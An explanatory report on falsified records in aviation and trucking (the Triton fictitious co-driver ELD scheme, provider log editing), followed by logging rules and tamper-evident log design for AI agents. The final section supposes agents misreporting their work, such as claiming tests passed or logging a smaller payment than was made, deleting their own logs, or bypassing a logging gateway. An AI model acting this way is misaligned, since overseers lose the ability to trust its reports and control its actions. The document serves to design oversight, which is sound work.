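A digital signature would have made Zamora's method much harder. To sign a certificate, the issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the certificate's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if a forger has changed a part number or a quantity. A buyer could run this check automatically on every £115 part instead of writing to Safran.

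The signature protects the document but doesn't tie it to a physical object. A dishonest dealer could copy a genuine signed certificate for 500 new bolts and send it out with several batches of 500 used ones, and every copy would pass the check. To stop this, the issuer would need a register showing who holds the certified parts and how many remain. Expensive parts would also need serial numbers that a mechanic could compare with the certificate. The system would have to stop accepting paper certificates too, or forgers would keep using them.

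Electronic signature software could also check a signer's authority before accepting a release. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a $69,948 fine against Holling Enterprises, a Florida repair station, for allegedly approving wheel and tire parts for return to service without being certified to do so. The company can still contest the fine. The software could block such an approval if the repair station had to use it.

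For the 787 tests, a digital signature would identify the account that recorded a test but, like a tamper-evident log, would not prevent a false entry. It would be better for the test instrument to send its reading, the time and the plane's identity straight to the record, much as an electronic logging device takes driving time from a truck's engine. A worker could then no longer type in a result for a test that never took place. A worker could still cheat by measuring one good connection several times and labeling the readings as coming from different connections, so an inspector would have to repeat some of the tests.

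Signatures would not have helped with the door plug, because nobody had entered a record of its removal. Boeing's production records were already electronic, and the software blocked final sign-off on a job until every listed step and linked problem was closed, but it checked only what had been entered. Boeing could have configured the software to require a removal record, or an explanation of why none was needed, before releasing any rivet job beside a plug. Such a rule works only for conflicts that someone has anticipated.

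Boeing's changes to its record system included shorter guidance, more training and a rule that only trained staff can start a removal record. The rule should improve the records, but more removals could go unrecorded if untrained workers open something and cannot log it. The redesigned plug depends less on paperwork. Boeing and Spirit developed cords that leave removed bolts hanging in view, and extra catches that hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing. Workers cannot install the wall panel until those catches are engaged. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design to planes in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

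## Falsified electronic truck logs and the response, 2022 to 2026

At 1:36 a.m. on December 16, 2022, a truck traveling at about 65 mph hit the back of a bus moving at 20 to 25 mph on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia. The crash threw all 23 people out of the bus and killed three of them. The truck driver never braked. His electronic logging device (ELD) accurately recorded when the truck moved and stopped, but it attributed some of his driving to a co-driver who was not there.

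### The missing co-driver

Two drivers sharing a truck can legally keep it moving for much longer than one, because each has a separate allowance of hours and one can rest in the sleeper berth while the other drives. Each has their own account on the logging device. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024) describes how Triton Logistics, the Illinois company that owned the truck in the collision, used this arrangement to hide excess hours.

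The driver told investigators that Triton had instructed him to stop and phone its hours-of-service department when he ran out of legal hours. Staff there would log him out and log in another driver, and he would keep driving. Four former Triton drivers described a similar process. Investigators found these drivers through roadside inspectors' notes, which mentioned co-drivers who had supposedly just gotten off at a truck stop.

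The two accounts on the crashed truck had the same Alabama license number, and their login names differed by two letters. The man the driver named as his co-driver told the NTSB that he did not know the driver and had never been in the truck with him. Triton had dismissed him eight days before the crash.

The NTSB treated the hours in both accounts as one person's work. He had been on duty for about 75 hours in the days before the crash, including 17.75 hours in one day.

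| Limit | What the combined record showed |
|---|---|
| 11 hours of driving between rests | Exceeded three times |
| 14-hour window for driving | Exceeded four times |
| 70 hours on duty in eight days | Exceeded by more than 4 hours within seven days |

In the three days before the crash, the truck driver had 7.5, 4 and 7 hours available for sleep, in stretches of one to five hours. In the final three minutes, the truck crossed the line onto the shoulder nine times. The NTSB concluded that fatigue caused the crash, that Triton's fictitious accounts contributed to the fatigue, and that the bus's low speed made the collision worse.

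Triton's chief executive and the manager of its hours-of-service department denied knowing about fictitious logins. The manager said an extra account might have been "a mistake". But drivers could not create accounts, so the NTSB held the company responsible. FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements* also reports the driver's claim that Triton used an office in Lithuania to alter logs.

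### Why the engine data stayed true

Nobody at Triton needed to change the engine data, because the fictitious account split the driver's time between two names without changing the total. The logs still contained all of his driving, with some of it attributed to the wrong name, so the NTSB could reconstruct his week precisely once it knew that both names belonged to him.

The ELD rule protects original log entries but does not require devices to track changes to login details or license numbers. Between December 16 and December 19, Triton replaced the co-driver's license number with one from Virginia, then uploaded the data to FMCSA. Triton said it was correcting improper information, but the NTSB thought the company might have been hiding the false account. Investigators could see the change because Triton had given them the data on the day of the crash, but they could not determine who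 made the change.

The NTSB therefore recommended that FMCSA require every device to keep an audit log. The audit log would record when each driver logged in, who logged them in, who edited their log, and any changes to license numbers or the list of active drivers. At Triton, it would have identified the employee who switched the accounts.

The NTSB suggested comparing the logs with payroll to check whether a co-driver exists, which an audit log would not show. Two drivers should receive two sets of wages. Payroll is the company's own record, so it is not fully independent, but faking it means sending wages to somebody. Triton paid its drivers by the mile, so a driver's improbably large paychecks should also have attracted attention.

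### What the cheating cost Triton

FMCSA reviewed Triton after the crash and fined it $36,170 for falsifying records, exceeding the driving limits and failing to test the driver for alcohol. It also gave the company a "conditional" safety rating, which means its safety controls are inadequate but it can continue operating.

Triton had 167 drivers. If an illegal shift adds three hours at 60 miles an hour and the company earns $2 a mile, each such shift brings in an extra $360. The fine then equals the revenue from about 100 of these shifts, or fewer than one per driver. This estimate leaves out fuel and wages, which reduce the gain. It also leaves out lawsuits and insurance, which can cost far more than a fine after a fatal crash, though a company has to pay those only if someone gets hurt.

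The chance of getting caught had also been low. FMCSA had never done a comprehensive on-site review of Triton. At the time of the crash, inspectors were ordering 2.5% of its drivers off the road, compared with a national average of 6%. False logs may have helped keep that rate low, because an inspector whose only evidence is a log showing two drivers with legal hours has no violation to cite. The company did worse on measures that its logs could not affect, and had been on federal alert for unsafe driving for a year.

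### When the provider edits the log

Triton's staff used only the device's normal functions. A company that makes or runs the devices has more ways to falsify logs, because it controls the software that stores the entries and produces the file an inspector reads. The rule requires original entries to be preserved, but this depends on the provider's compliance.

Heavy Duty Trucking reports that, according to Kevin Grove of the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA) had found cases in which providers edited logs themselves. The CVSA is an organization of safety officials and industry representatives that writes the standards for roadside inspections.

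The most detailed public allegations concern Extra Mile International, a carrier with about 200 trucks, and a device called Phoenix ELD. According to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026), Extra Mile drivers said in sworn declarations that the carrier's logging device came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. Court documents and reporting by the magazine Overdrive linked the alleged scheme to Phoenix. FMCSA has removed Phoenix from its list of registered devices, which is consistent with the drivers' account but does not prove it, since a device can lose its registration for other reasons.

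FMCSA made similar allegations about other providers in November 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports that some allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some produced logs in which trucks traveled at up to 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter. A 715-mile trip takes 11 hours at a realistic 65 mph, which uses a driver's entire legal allowance, but only five and a half hours at 130 mph.

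The opportunities to cheat have changed with each type of record:

| Who alters the record | What remains accurate | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A driver with a paper log | Nothing in the log itself | Fuel, toll and shipping records |
| A carrier using a false co-driver account | The truck's movements | Payroll, or an interview with the co-driver |
| A provider changing stored data | Possibly nothing in the log | Data held by another company |

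Provider-side editing brings back the main weakness of paper logs, because the movement data may be false too. It also spreads more easily, because one provider can invent consistent records for hundreds of customers, whereas a driver with two paper logbooks had to invent them for every trip. In the deterrence model, this lowers *c*, the cost of falsifying. It may also lower *d*, the chance of exposure, because a roadside officer receives a neat electronic file from a registered device.

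Trucks now carry other recorders, though. Triton's truck had a Samsara camera system that logged the time and the truck's location and speed, and its ELD came from a different company, RoadStar. The NTSB found the ELD's driving times accurate. If a provider had shortened those times, the camera system's record would have contradicted them, and an investigator who knew about that record could have asked for it.

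### Counting false logs and revoked devices

Roadside inspectors reported 58,382 false-log violations for 2025. This figure covers much more than tampered devices, since it includes false entries about rest. It leaves out false logs that inspectors did not recognize or never saw. A year's total can also change later, because states can add late inspection reports and carriers can contest violations.

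The number of devices FMCSA removed is easier to establish, but news reports count them differently. According to CCJ, the agency had removed 79 since January 2025 by May 20, 2026, when it revoked 12 devices. On November 12, 2026, it took 133 off the list, a one-day record. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same action. Both figures are correct because, as Lockridge explains, FMCSA revoked 121 devices and providers voluntarily withdrew the other 12. Annual totals, including those for 2025, can also differ depending on whether they include withdrawals or subtract devices that FMCSA later restored.

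The two published figures add up to 212 removals between January 2025 and mid-November 2026. This total is not a count of fraudulent devices, because FMCSA can revoke a registration for technical faults, which some providers correct. The head of First ELD, which had two devices removed in May, said the company was working with the agency to get back on the list. FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) reports that one of the devices removed on November 12 returned six days later.

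FMCSA was looking harder and chose when to announce the removals, so the jump in November also does not mean that cheating increased that much in 2026. A count of devices does not measure how many trucks used them, because a popular device and one with a handful of customers each count once.

Revoking a device may not take its software off the market. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, another industry group, think dozens of registered devices may run on shared software platforms. Two of the devices FMCSA revoked in May, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, had the same address and ownership as Phoenix. Meiborg, an industry critic, told Heavy Duty Trucking that revoked providers copy their code and open a new company the following week.

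If that is common, revocation is a weak penalty, because providers lose a brand name but keep the business. Selling the same software under several names is not fraudulent in itself, and it can help investigators, since a fault in one device is a reason to examine all the others built on the same platform.

### Crashes among fleets cited for tampering

FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) reports that, according to a forthcoming CVSA study, fleets cited for tampering with ELDs have a 56% higher crash rate. Tampering could well cause crashes by letting tired people drive, as it did near Williamsburg, but several other factors could account for some or all of the difference.

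A company willing to falsify logs may also neglect its brakes or hire drivers with poor records. If so, its trucks would crash more often even if its logs were accurate. Triton, for example, had ordered its truck without the manufacturer's standard automatic emergency braking, which the NTSB thought might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

Driving for 14 hours instead of 11 also adds about 27% more miles, so crashes per truck would rise by about 27% even if each mile were no more dangerous. Tampering would still be responsible for those extra crashes because it allowed the additional driving, but without it another truck would probably have had to carry the same freight.

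Crashes can also lead to citations. Federal software gives each carrier a score that helps officers decide which trucks to inspect. After the post-crash review and later inspections, Triton's score rose from 61 to 97 out of 100, making officers more likely to stop its trucks. They inspected Triton's trucks and drivers 211 times between that review and February 2024, and cited false logs in three of those inspections. A fleet that had cheated as much but had not crashed might have escaped notice and ended up in the comparison group.

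Another reason for caution is that hours violations were a poor predictor of crashes in the National Academies' analysis. A better test would follow the same fleets over time. Researchers might be able to do this with the November removals, by comparing crashes before and after fleets lost devices that had allowed cheating. Fleets that lost a device for a minor technical fault could be the control group. Researchers would also need to check whether drivers sped more once they could no longer falsify their hours.

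The 56% figure is still useful for deciding whom to inspect. An officer with time to check one truck in a hundred wants to find dangerous carriers, and a citation for tampering can help identify them even if the tampering did not cause the crashes.

### Vetting, roadside orders and cross-checks

FMCSA's first major change was to tighten vetting for the list of logging devices. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) dates the stricter vetting to December 2025. According to Lockridge's *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (2026), the change added safeguards to the approval process but did not require testing by an outside body. Manufacturers continued to certify their own products.

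Vetting can stop an applicant with a false address or a known history of fraud. It is less useful against a provider that registers a compliant device and starts editing logs later. It also does nothing about devices already on the list, so FMCSA also needed the revocations.

Since April 2026, inspectors have also been able to put a driver out of service for ELD tampering, which bars the driver from continuing until the order ends. This penalty is immediate, while a fine can arrive months later, and it also hurts the carrier by delaying its load. But it falls first on the driver, who may have had little choice if the company and its provider arranged the editing. By May, Oregon had put 283 "ELD cheats" out of service, according to a headline in CCJ. The magazine also noted that wholesale fabrication is hard to detect at the roadside, so the new penalty raises *P* but does little to raise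 *d*.

To raise *d*, an inspector has to find evidence that the provider did not write, such as fuel receipts and toll records, which are as useful now as they were with paper logs. The NTSB also asked CVSA to tell its members about the Williamsburg crash and the importance of comparing log data with information about drivers and employees. A phone call to a supposed co-driver may be enough. Computers can screen many logs for impossible speeds or for one license number on two accounts, but these checks catch only careless falsification.

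Carriers using a revoked device have 60 days to replace it, which for the November removals runs to mid-January 2027. Under the instructions for the May revocations, drivers had to stop using the device immediately and switch to paper logs or logging software. A carrier that had been cheating electronically could then spend two months on paper, the system that ELDs were supposed to replace. The grace period is fair to honest carriers, though, because they had bought a device from the government's list.

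FMCSA does not appear to have proposed a new federal rule on any of this by early December 2026. In September 2022, three months before the Williamsburg crash, it asked for public comment on possible revisions to the ELD rule, including its certification process. The later changes to vetting and enforcement did not require a new rule, but without one the audit log that the NTSB recommended remains optional. A bill in Congress, the GHOSTRUCK Act, targets ELD fraud. The trucking industry supports it, according to Guthrie (2026), *Trucking industry supports GHOSTRUCK Act to crack down on ELD fraud*.

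### The case for independent certification

On November 16, 2026, the American Trucking Associations published a plan with six recommendations, three of which it thought FMCSA could carry out fairly quickly without new regulations. Its main proposal was to replace self-certification with certification by an independent third party, as in Canada. It also wanted continuing reviews, because a device's software changes after its first approval. Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* reports that CVSA supports third-party certification too.

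The argument against letting manufacturers certify their own devices is strong, because some carriers will pay for a device that lets them break the rules. Ohr, in *White-labeled and vulnerable*, argues that self-certification turns a safety product into a possible way to evade the hours limits. But an outside certifier can also have a reason to please the device makers, if they choose and pay it.

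A field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much that matters. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire an independent auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at a randomly selected half of 473 plants, while the rest kept the usual system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

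| | Usual system | Experiment | Possible equivalent for ELDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | FMCSA assigns a testing laboratory |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate | A fund that all providers pay into |
| Who checks the auditor | Usually nobody | A second team repeats a random sample of readings | A second laboratory retests devices taken from trucks |

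In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with repeat measurements, known as back-checks. Under the usual system, plants had often paid less than honest measurements would cost, which suggests they wanted the certificate and cared little about the measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that about 59% did. Many reported readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the experiment. The improvement therefore came largely from the incentives, and the experiment attracting more honest people cannot fully explain it.

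The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if their emissions were reported accurately, because the regulator reserved such penalties for extreme violations.

The most important result for trucking is probably how badly Gujarat's usual system performed, even though its auditors were already third parties. If FMCSA required outside certification but let each provider choose its own certifier, it could end up with the same arrangement. The experiment supports using certifiers whose income does not depend on the provider's approval and whose work is checked by someone else. Coglianese and Lazer also worry about auditors whom firms select and pay.

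The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show which mattered most. FMCSA might get most of the benefit from back-checks alone, or very little. Gujarat's plants also differ from logging devices in what an auditor has to measure. At a plant, auditors can measure the harm directly by sampling smoke from the chimney, and a second team can repeat the test a few weeks later. But a logging device can record perfectly in a laboratory even if its provider's support staff erase driving time for customers who call.

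A certification test of the device alone would miss a provider that edits logs for its customers. It could still catch a device that records driving time wrongly or fails to preserve original entries, and requiring a secure audit log would make secret edits harder. To detect an editing service, testers would have to examine what the provider does for its customers. For example, FMCSA could put independent location trackers on a random sample of trucks and compare their data with the logs the provider later produced. Investigators could also pose as a carrier and ask for extra driving hours. These checks would have to continue after certification, because a provider can change its software or start a new service once it has passed.

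Repeated checks would cost money. Small providers would find them harder to afford and would probably pass the cost on to carriers. It would be cheaper to check mainly devices whose logs conflict with other records or whose software matches a revoked product's, and to check some others at random so that no provider could count on avoiding checks.

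## Logging duties and log design for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Regulators had to connect a recorder to truck engines to get driving times that drivers did not write themselves. An AI agent needs no added sensor, because it acts by sending text and commands through software, and the company running it can copy each one as it is sent. But that company usually controls the computers that store the copies, so it can edit the copies, much as some logging-device providers allegedly edited drivers' hours. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for some agents from December 2027, but it lets companies decide most of what the logs contain and does not require protection against editing.

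### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out in full, requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Notes that an employee types up afterwards would not satisfy it. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

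- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially;
- helping the provider, the company that developed the system, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, the organization using the system, to monitor its operation.

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record.

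Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. American trucking companies also keep drivers' logs for six months. Six months may be too short for harm that takes time to emerge. A job applicant who learns after seven months that an agent rejected her unfairly may find that the log no longer exists.

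Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. Suppose an employer screens applicants with an agent from a software firm. The agent runs on another company's model and checks qualifications in a fourth company's database, so an investigator may need records from all four. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, restates that the software firm and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The firm could use that agreement to obtain its suppliers' logs.

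A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. An authority could check that report against the log.

The EU AI Act's fines give companies a weaker reason to be honest than aviation penalties do. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* puts the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. In the deterrence model, the penalty for lying (*P*) is therefore smaller than the penalty for the violation (*F*). In aviation, a mechanic risks more by lying about a bad repair than by making one. However, a company that falsified its logs might face both fines, because it would probably have broken the logging duty too.

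### Which agents the Act covers

The Act has no separate legal category for agents. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, explains that the duties that apply to an agent depend on its intended use. Few may apply to an agent that summarizes internal documents. If its owner connects it to hiring records and uses it to rank applicants, it may become high-risk, even though the model is the same.

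A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or its intended use can be listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and triaging emergency calls. An agent designed only to write software or buy office supplies would normally fit neither description, even if it could delete a company's database or spend its money.

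A system's intended use depends largely on how its provider describes it, so providers could word their descriptions to avoid the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aim to limit this by classifying a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. A general office agent could therefore need logs because of how its provider markets it.

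The European Commission published draft guidelines for comment in May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft, regulators would assess complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a provider could not escape the rules by dividing a task among several agents. If one agent collects résumés, another scores them and a third writes the rejections, all three would belong to one hiring system. The guidelines will not be binding, and providers will still make the first assessment themselves.

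### The delay to December 2027

The logging duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, for systems in Annex III. The European Union adopted its amending regulation on July 8 and published it on July 24, nine days before the deadline. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons for the postponement were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12, as shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

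Many agents may be exempt from the duties for longer. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the logging requirement, which gives providers a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. How long the exemption lasts for other systems may depend on whether regulators treat replacing an agent's underlying model as a significant change.

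The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine, and that code creates no logging duty.

### Does the Act demand tamper-evident logs?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention append-only or tamper-evident records, so a company could satisfy its wording with an ordinary file that an administrator can edit. People who write about agent logging often claim that the article does require such records. For example, the opening post of *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that this is what Article 12 means in practice.

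The writer in Help Net Security, who is developing a product that signs agents' logs, acknowledges that the article does not say "tamper-proof". But he argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected. This goes too far. Drivers could easily falsify paper logbooks, and officers still learned a good deal by comparing them with fuel receipts. Similarly, an editable agent log that agrees with a bank's records is good evidence that the agent made the payments listed in it.

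Technical standards might still make tamper evidence common. Two drafts that cover AI logging, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, were unfinished in spring 2026. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company following an officially recognized European standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. If such a standard included tamper evidence, many companies would follow it for the legal protection, though they could try to show compliance another way.

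### Incident reports and audits in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the large developers of the most powerful models. Their laws require reports and audits, but not a log of each agent's actions. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits.

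| Law | Main check on the developer | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Reports critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergoes an independent audit every year | 2028 |

A short deadline gets information to officials sooner, but the developer still has to judge whether an event must be reported. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent wiping one customer's files would probably not qualify.

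Developers cannot report incidents they never notice, so these laws give them some reason to keep good logs. But an official who receives only the report is in the same position as NHTSA when it read Cruise's first written account of the San Francisco crash. The Illinois audits could help if auditors compare the reports with the logs behind them. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests that how well the audits work will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

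### What a useful agent log holds

Jones gives the example of an agent that refunds a customer in a few seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. To establish this, an investigator needs records of what the agent requested and what happened. Agents also describe their own work, often fluently, and a log should keep those descriptions separate from the source records.

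| Item | Source record | The agent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, and the person or company it acts for | The login it used and the registered owner of that login | The name it gives itself |
| Model version | The version the server ran | Which model it believes it is |
| Instructions | The exact text it received | Its summary of the task |
| Tool calls | Each command, copied as it was sent | Its reason for the command |
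| Results | The tool's reply | "All the tests passed" |
| Approvals | The approver's login and decision | A statement that someone agreed |
| Time | The recording computer's clock | How long it thinks the work took |

The agent's account is still worth keeping. If an agent writes that all the tests passed but the log contains no command to run them, the mismatch is evidence of a problem. However, an accurate copy of the agent's statement does not establish that the tests passed, just as a mechanic's signature does not establish that anyone greased the screw.

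The same caution applies to the reasoning that many models write before they act. An investigator may find a motive there, but the text can be incomplete or misleading. A figure such as "95% confident" is also part of the agent's own account, even if it looks precise.

So that an agent's actions can be traced, the company needs to give it its own login and record who assigned its task before it starts work. When one agent passes work to another, the log has to link the two, or it won't show who gave the second agent its instructions.

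### One proposed format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for these logs. Raza Sharif, who works for a company called CyberSecAI, submitted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and the task force's page lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission. The second version is dated August 19, 2026, and expires six months later unless he updates it.

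The draft requires 12 fields in every entry, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action and its outcome. An action can be a tool call, a tool's response, a decision, a delegation to another agent, a referral to a human, an error, or an event such as starting or stopping. Optional fields include the model's identity and details of any human who overrode the agent.

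Some of the information an investigator would most want is therefore optional or missing. An entry can follow the format without naming the model. The format has no field for the person or company the agent acts for, although the agent's identifier may include a company name. The draft recommends recording a code computed from the agent's settings, which can show that the settings changed but not what they were.

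The draft's most useful feature may be that it requires two log entries for each important action in a high-risk system. The recorder must write one before the agent sends a message, moves money or changes anything else outside itself, and another afterwards with the result. If the system crashes halfway through a payment, an investigator can use the first entry to see where to look. The first entry also shows that a permission check came before the payment, provided that its timestamp is genuine. The draft supports timestamps from an outside service for this reason.

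Sharif's account of the law is less reliable. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, and it states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognized standards, although the official text contains no such requirement.

### How a hash chain works

The draft makes logs tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change almost always gives a different one. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

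In a toy version, you get an entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the number in the entry, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Suppose a manager lets an agent spend up to €500 on chairs, but the agent pays €900.

| Entry | What it records | Previous hash it contains | Calculation of its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves €500 | None, counted as 0 | 0 + 500 = 500, remainder 15 |
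| 2 | Agent pays €900 | 15 | 150 + 900 = 1,050, remainder 80 |
| 3 | Supplier ships 30 chairs | 80 | 800 + 30 = 830, remainder 54 |

Someone now changes the payment in entry 2 from €900 to €490 to hide the overspending. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 150 + 490 = 640, which leaves a remainder of 58. Entry 3 still contains 80, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log.

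The toy hash is easy to beat because it has only 97 possible values. Changing €900 to €415 would also give 80, and the auditor would not notice the change. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a standard method with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

### What a hash chain cannot do

A hash chain, like any tamper-evident log, cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the agent records a payment of €490 when it paid €900, every hash in the chain will still match.

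The hash chain does not reveal unlogged actions either. If the agent also bought a desk and nobody logged it, entry 3 would still follow entry 2 with the correct hash. The chain shows a gap only if someone removes an entry after it was written. Removing the newest entries leaves no gap, because no later entry contains their hashes. Sharif's draft partly deals with this by ending each session with an entry that gives the number of entries.

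The log's owner can also rebuild the chain. After changing entry 2 to €490, the owner replaces the 80 in entry 3 with 58. The hash of entry 3 becomes 580 + 30 = 610, which leaves a remainder of 28. Every link now matches, and an auditor who sees only this log has no reason to suspect it. A computer could rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds.

The remedy is to store a hash with someone the owner does not control. If an outside service had received the original final hash, 54, on the day of the purchase, the rebuilt log would not match, because its final hash is 28. The service does not need to see the log, and the hash of a long record reveals almost nothing about its contents. Jones mentions a project called Agent Action Capsule that uses an independent log in a similar way.

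A company that deposits a hash of its log once a day has up to a day to rewrite events without outsiders being able to detect the change. If it deposits one every minute, it has to falsify events almost immediately, probably before it knows which ones will cause trouble. But a company that plans to lie from the start can still deposit the hash of a false log.

### Logging outside the agent's reach

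An agent that writes its own log is in the position of a driver with a paper logbook. It may record a step wrongly or leave one out, and if it has permission to edit files, it may be able to delete the log. Sharif's draft accepts self-recording for agents with little or no verified identity but recommends a separate recorder for the rest. The usual choice is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. For a refund, it could work as follows:

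1. The agent asks the gateway to refund €400.
2. The gateway writes the request to the log.
3. It checks the request against the company's rules and logs the decision.
4. If the rules allow the refund, it sends the order to the payment service, using a password that the agent never sees.
5. It logs the service's reply and passes it to the agent.

Keeping the password from the agent makes the gateway hard to avoid, because an agent that knew it could contact the payment service directly and leave no log entry. The gateway should also block actions when it can't write to the log, since otherwise anyone could act unrecorded by disabling the log. The storage system should accept new entries from the gateway without letting the agent change old ones.

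A gateway works well for a narrow task such as refunds, but less well for an agent that can run any program on a computer. One approved command might start a script that sends hundreds of messages, and the gateway would log only the command. To capture the rest, the company would also have to record activity in the computer's operating system and on its network.

Sharif writes that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries. That is true of the software, but the company that runs the agent often runs the gateway too, and it may have a strong incentive to do so after an expensive mistake. The audit log that the NTSB recommended for trucks would be just as useful for AI agents.

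### Matching the log with other companies' records

Agents leave many independent traces because they often work through other companies' systems. A bank records payments, a website records visits and orders, and a tool provider records the requests it receives.

Suppose a company's agents logged 1,000 payments last month and its bank recorded 1,002. An auditor matches them by reference number and finds 997 in both lists. Three payments appear only in the company's log, perhaps because the bank declined them or because an agent reported payments it never made. Five appear only in the bank's records. These five matter more because nobody logged them, and a hash chain would not have revealed that they were missing.

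The auditor must start from the bank's list as well as the company's. An auditor who only looked up each logged payment at the bank would find the three doubtful entries but miss the five unlogged payments. The bank should send its records directly to the auditor, so that the company cannot remove entries first.

This works only where someone else kept a record. An agent that reads confidential files on its own company's server may leave no trace elsewhere. A website's logs may show that a visit came from a particular company but not which agent made it, unless the agents identify themselves separately. Outside firms also delete their logs on their own schedules, and the AI Act does not require a website to keep records because someone else's high-risk agent visited it.

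### Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of review

A complete agent log can contain customers' messages, medical details and a minute-by-minute record of what the agent's human supervisors do. Sharif proposes keeping raw inputs and outputs out of the audit trail and recording only their hashes. An investigator with a copy of an email can use the hash to confirm that the agent received that same email. A company that needs the originals can store them separately, with tighter access.

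Hashing doesn't always keep data private, because some values are easy to guess. A refund under €1,000, for example, has only about 100,000 possible amounts, counting to the cent. Someone who knows the other details in the hashed data can use a computer to try every amount almost instantly and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the data before hashing it prevents this. Hashing also makes the log less useful, because an auditor can't read the amount of a payment from its hash. If the company deletes the originals, an investigator may be able to prove that a message existed but not what it said.

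A person may also have a legal right to have their data erased, which conflicts with a log that nobody can change. In Sharif's draft, the company replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's time and original hash and gives the reason for deletion, so the chain can continue. But a company could delete an embarrassing entry this way and cite privacy as the reason. Auditors would see that an entry had been deleted, so they should check the erasure request behind each tombstone.

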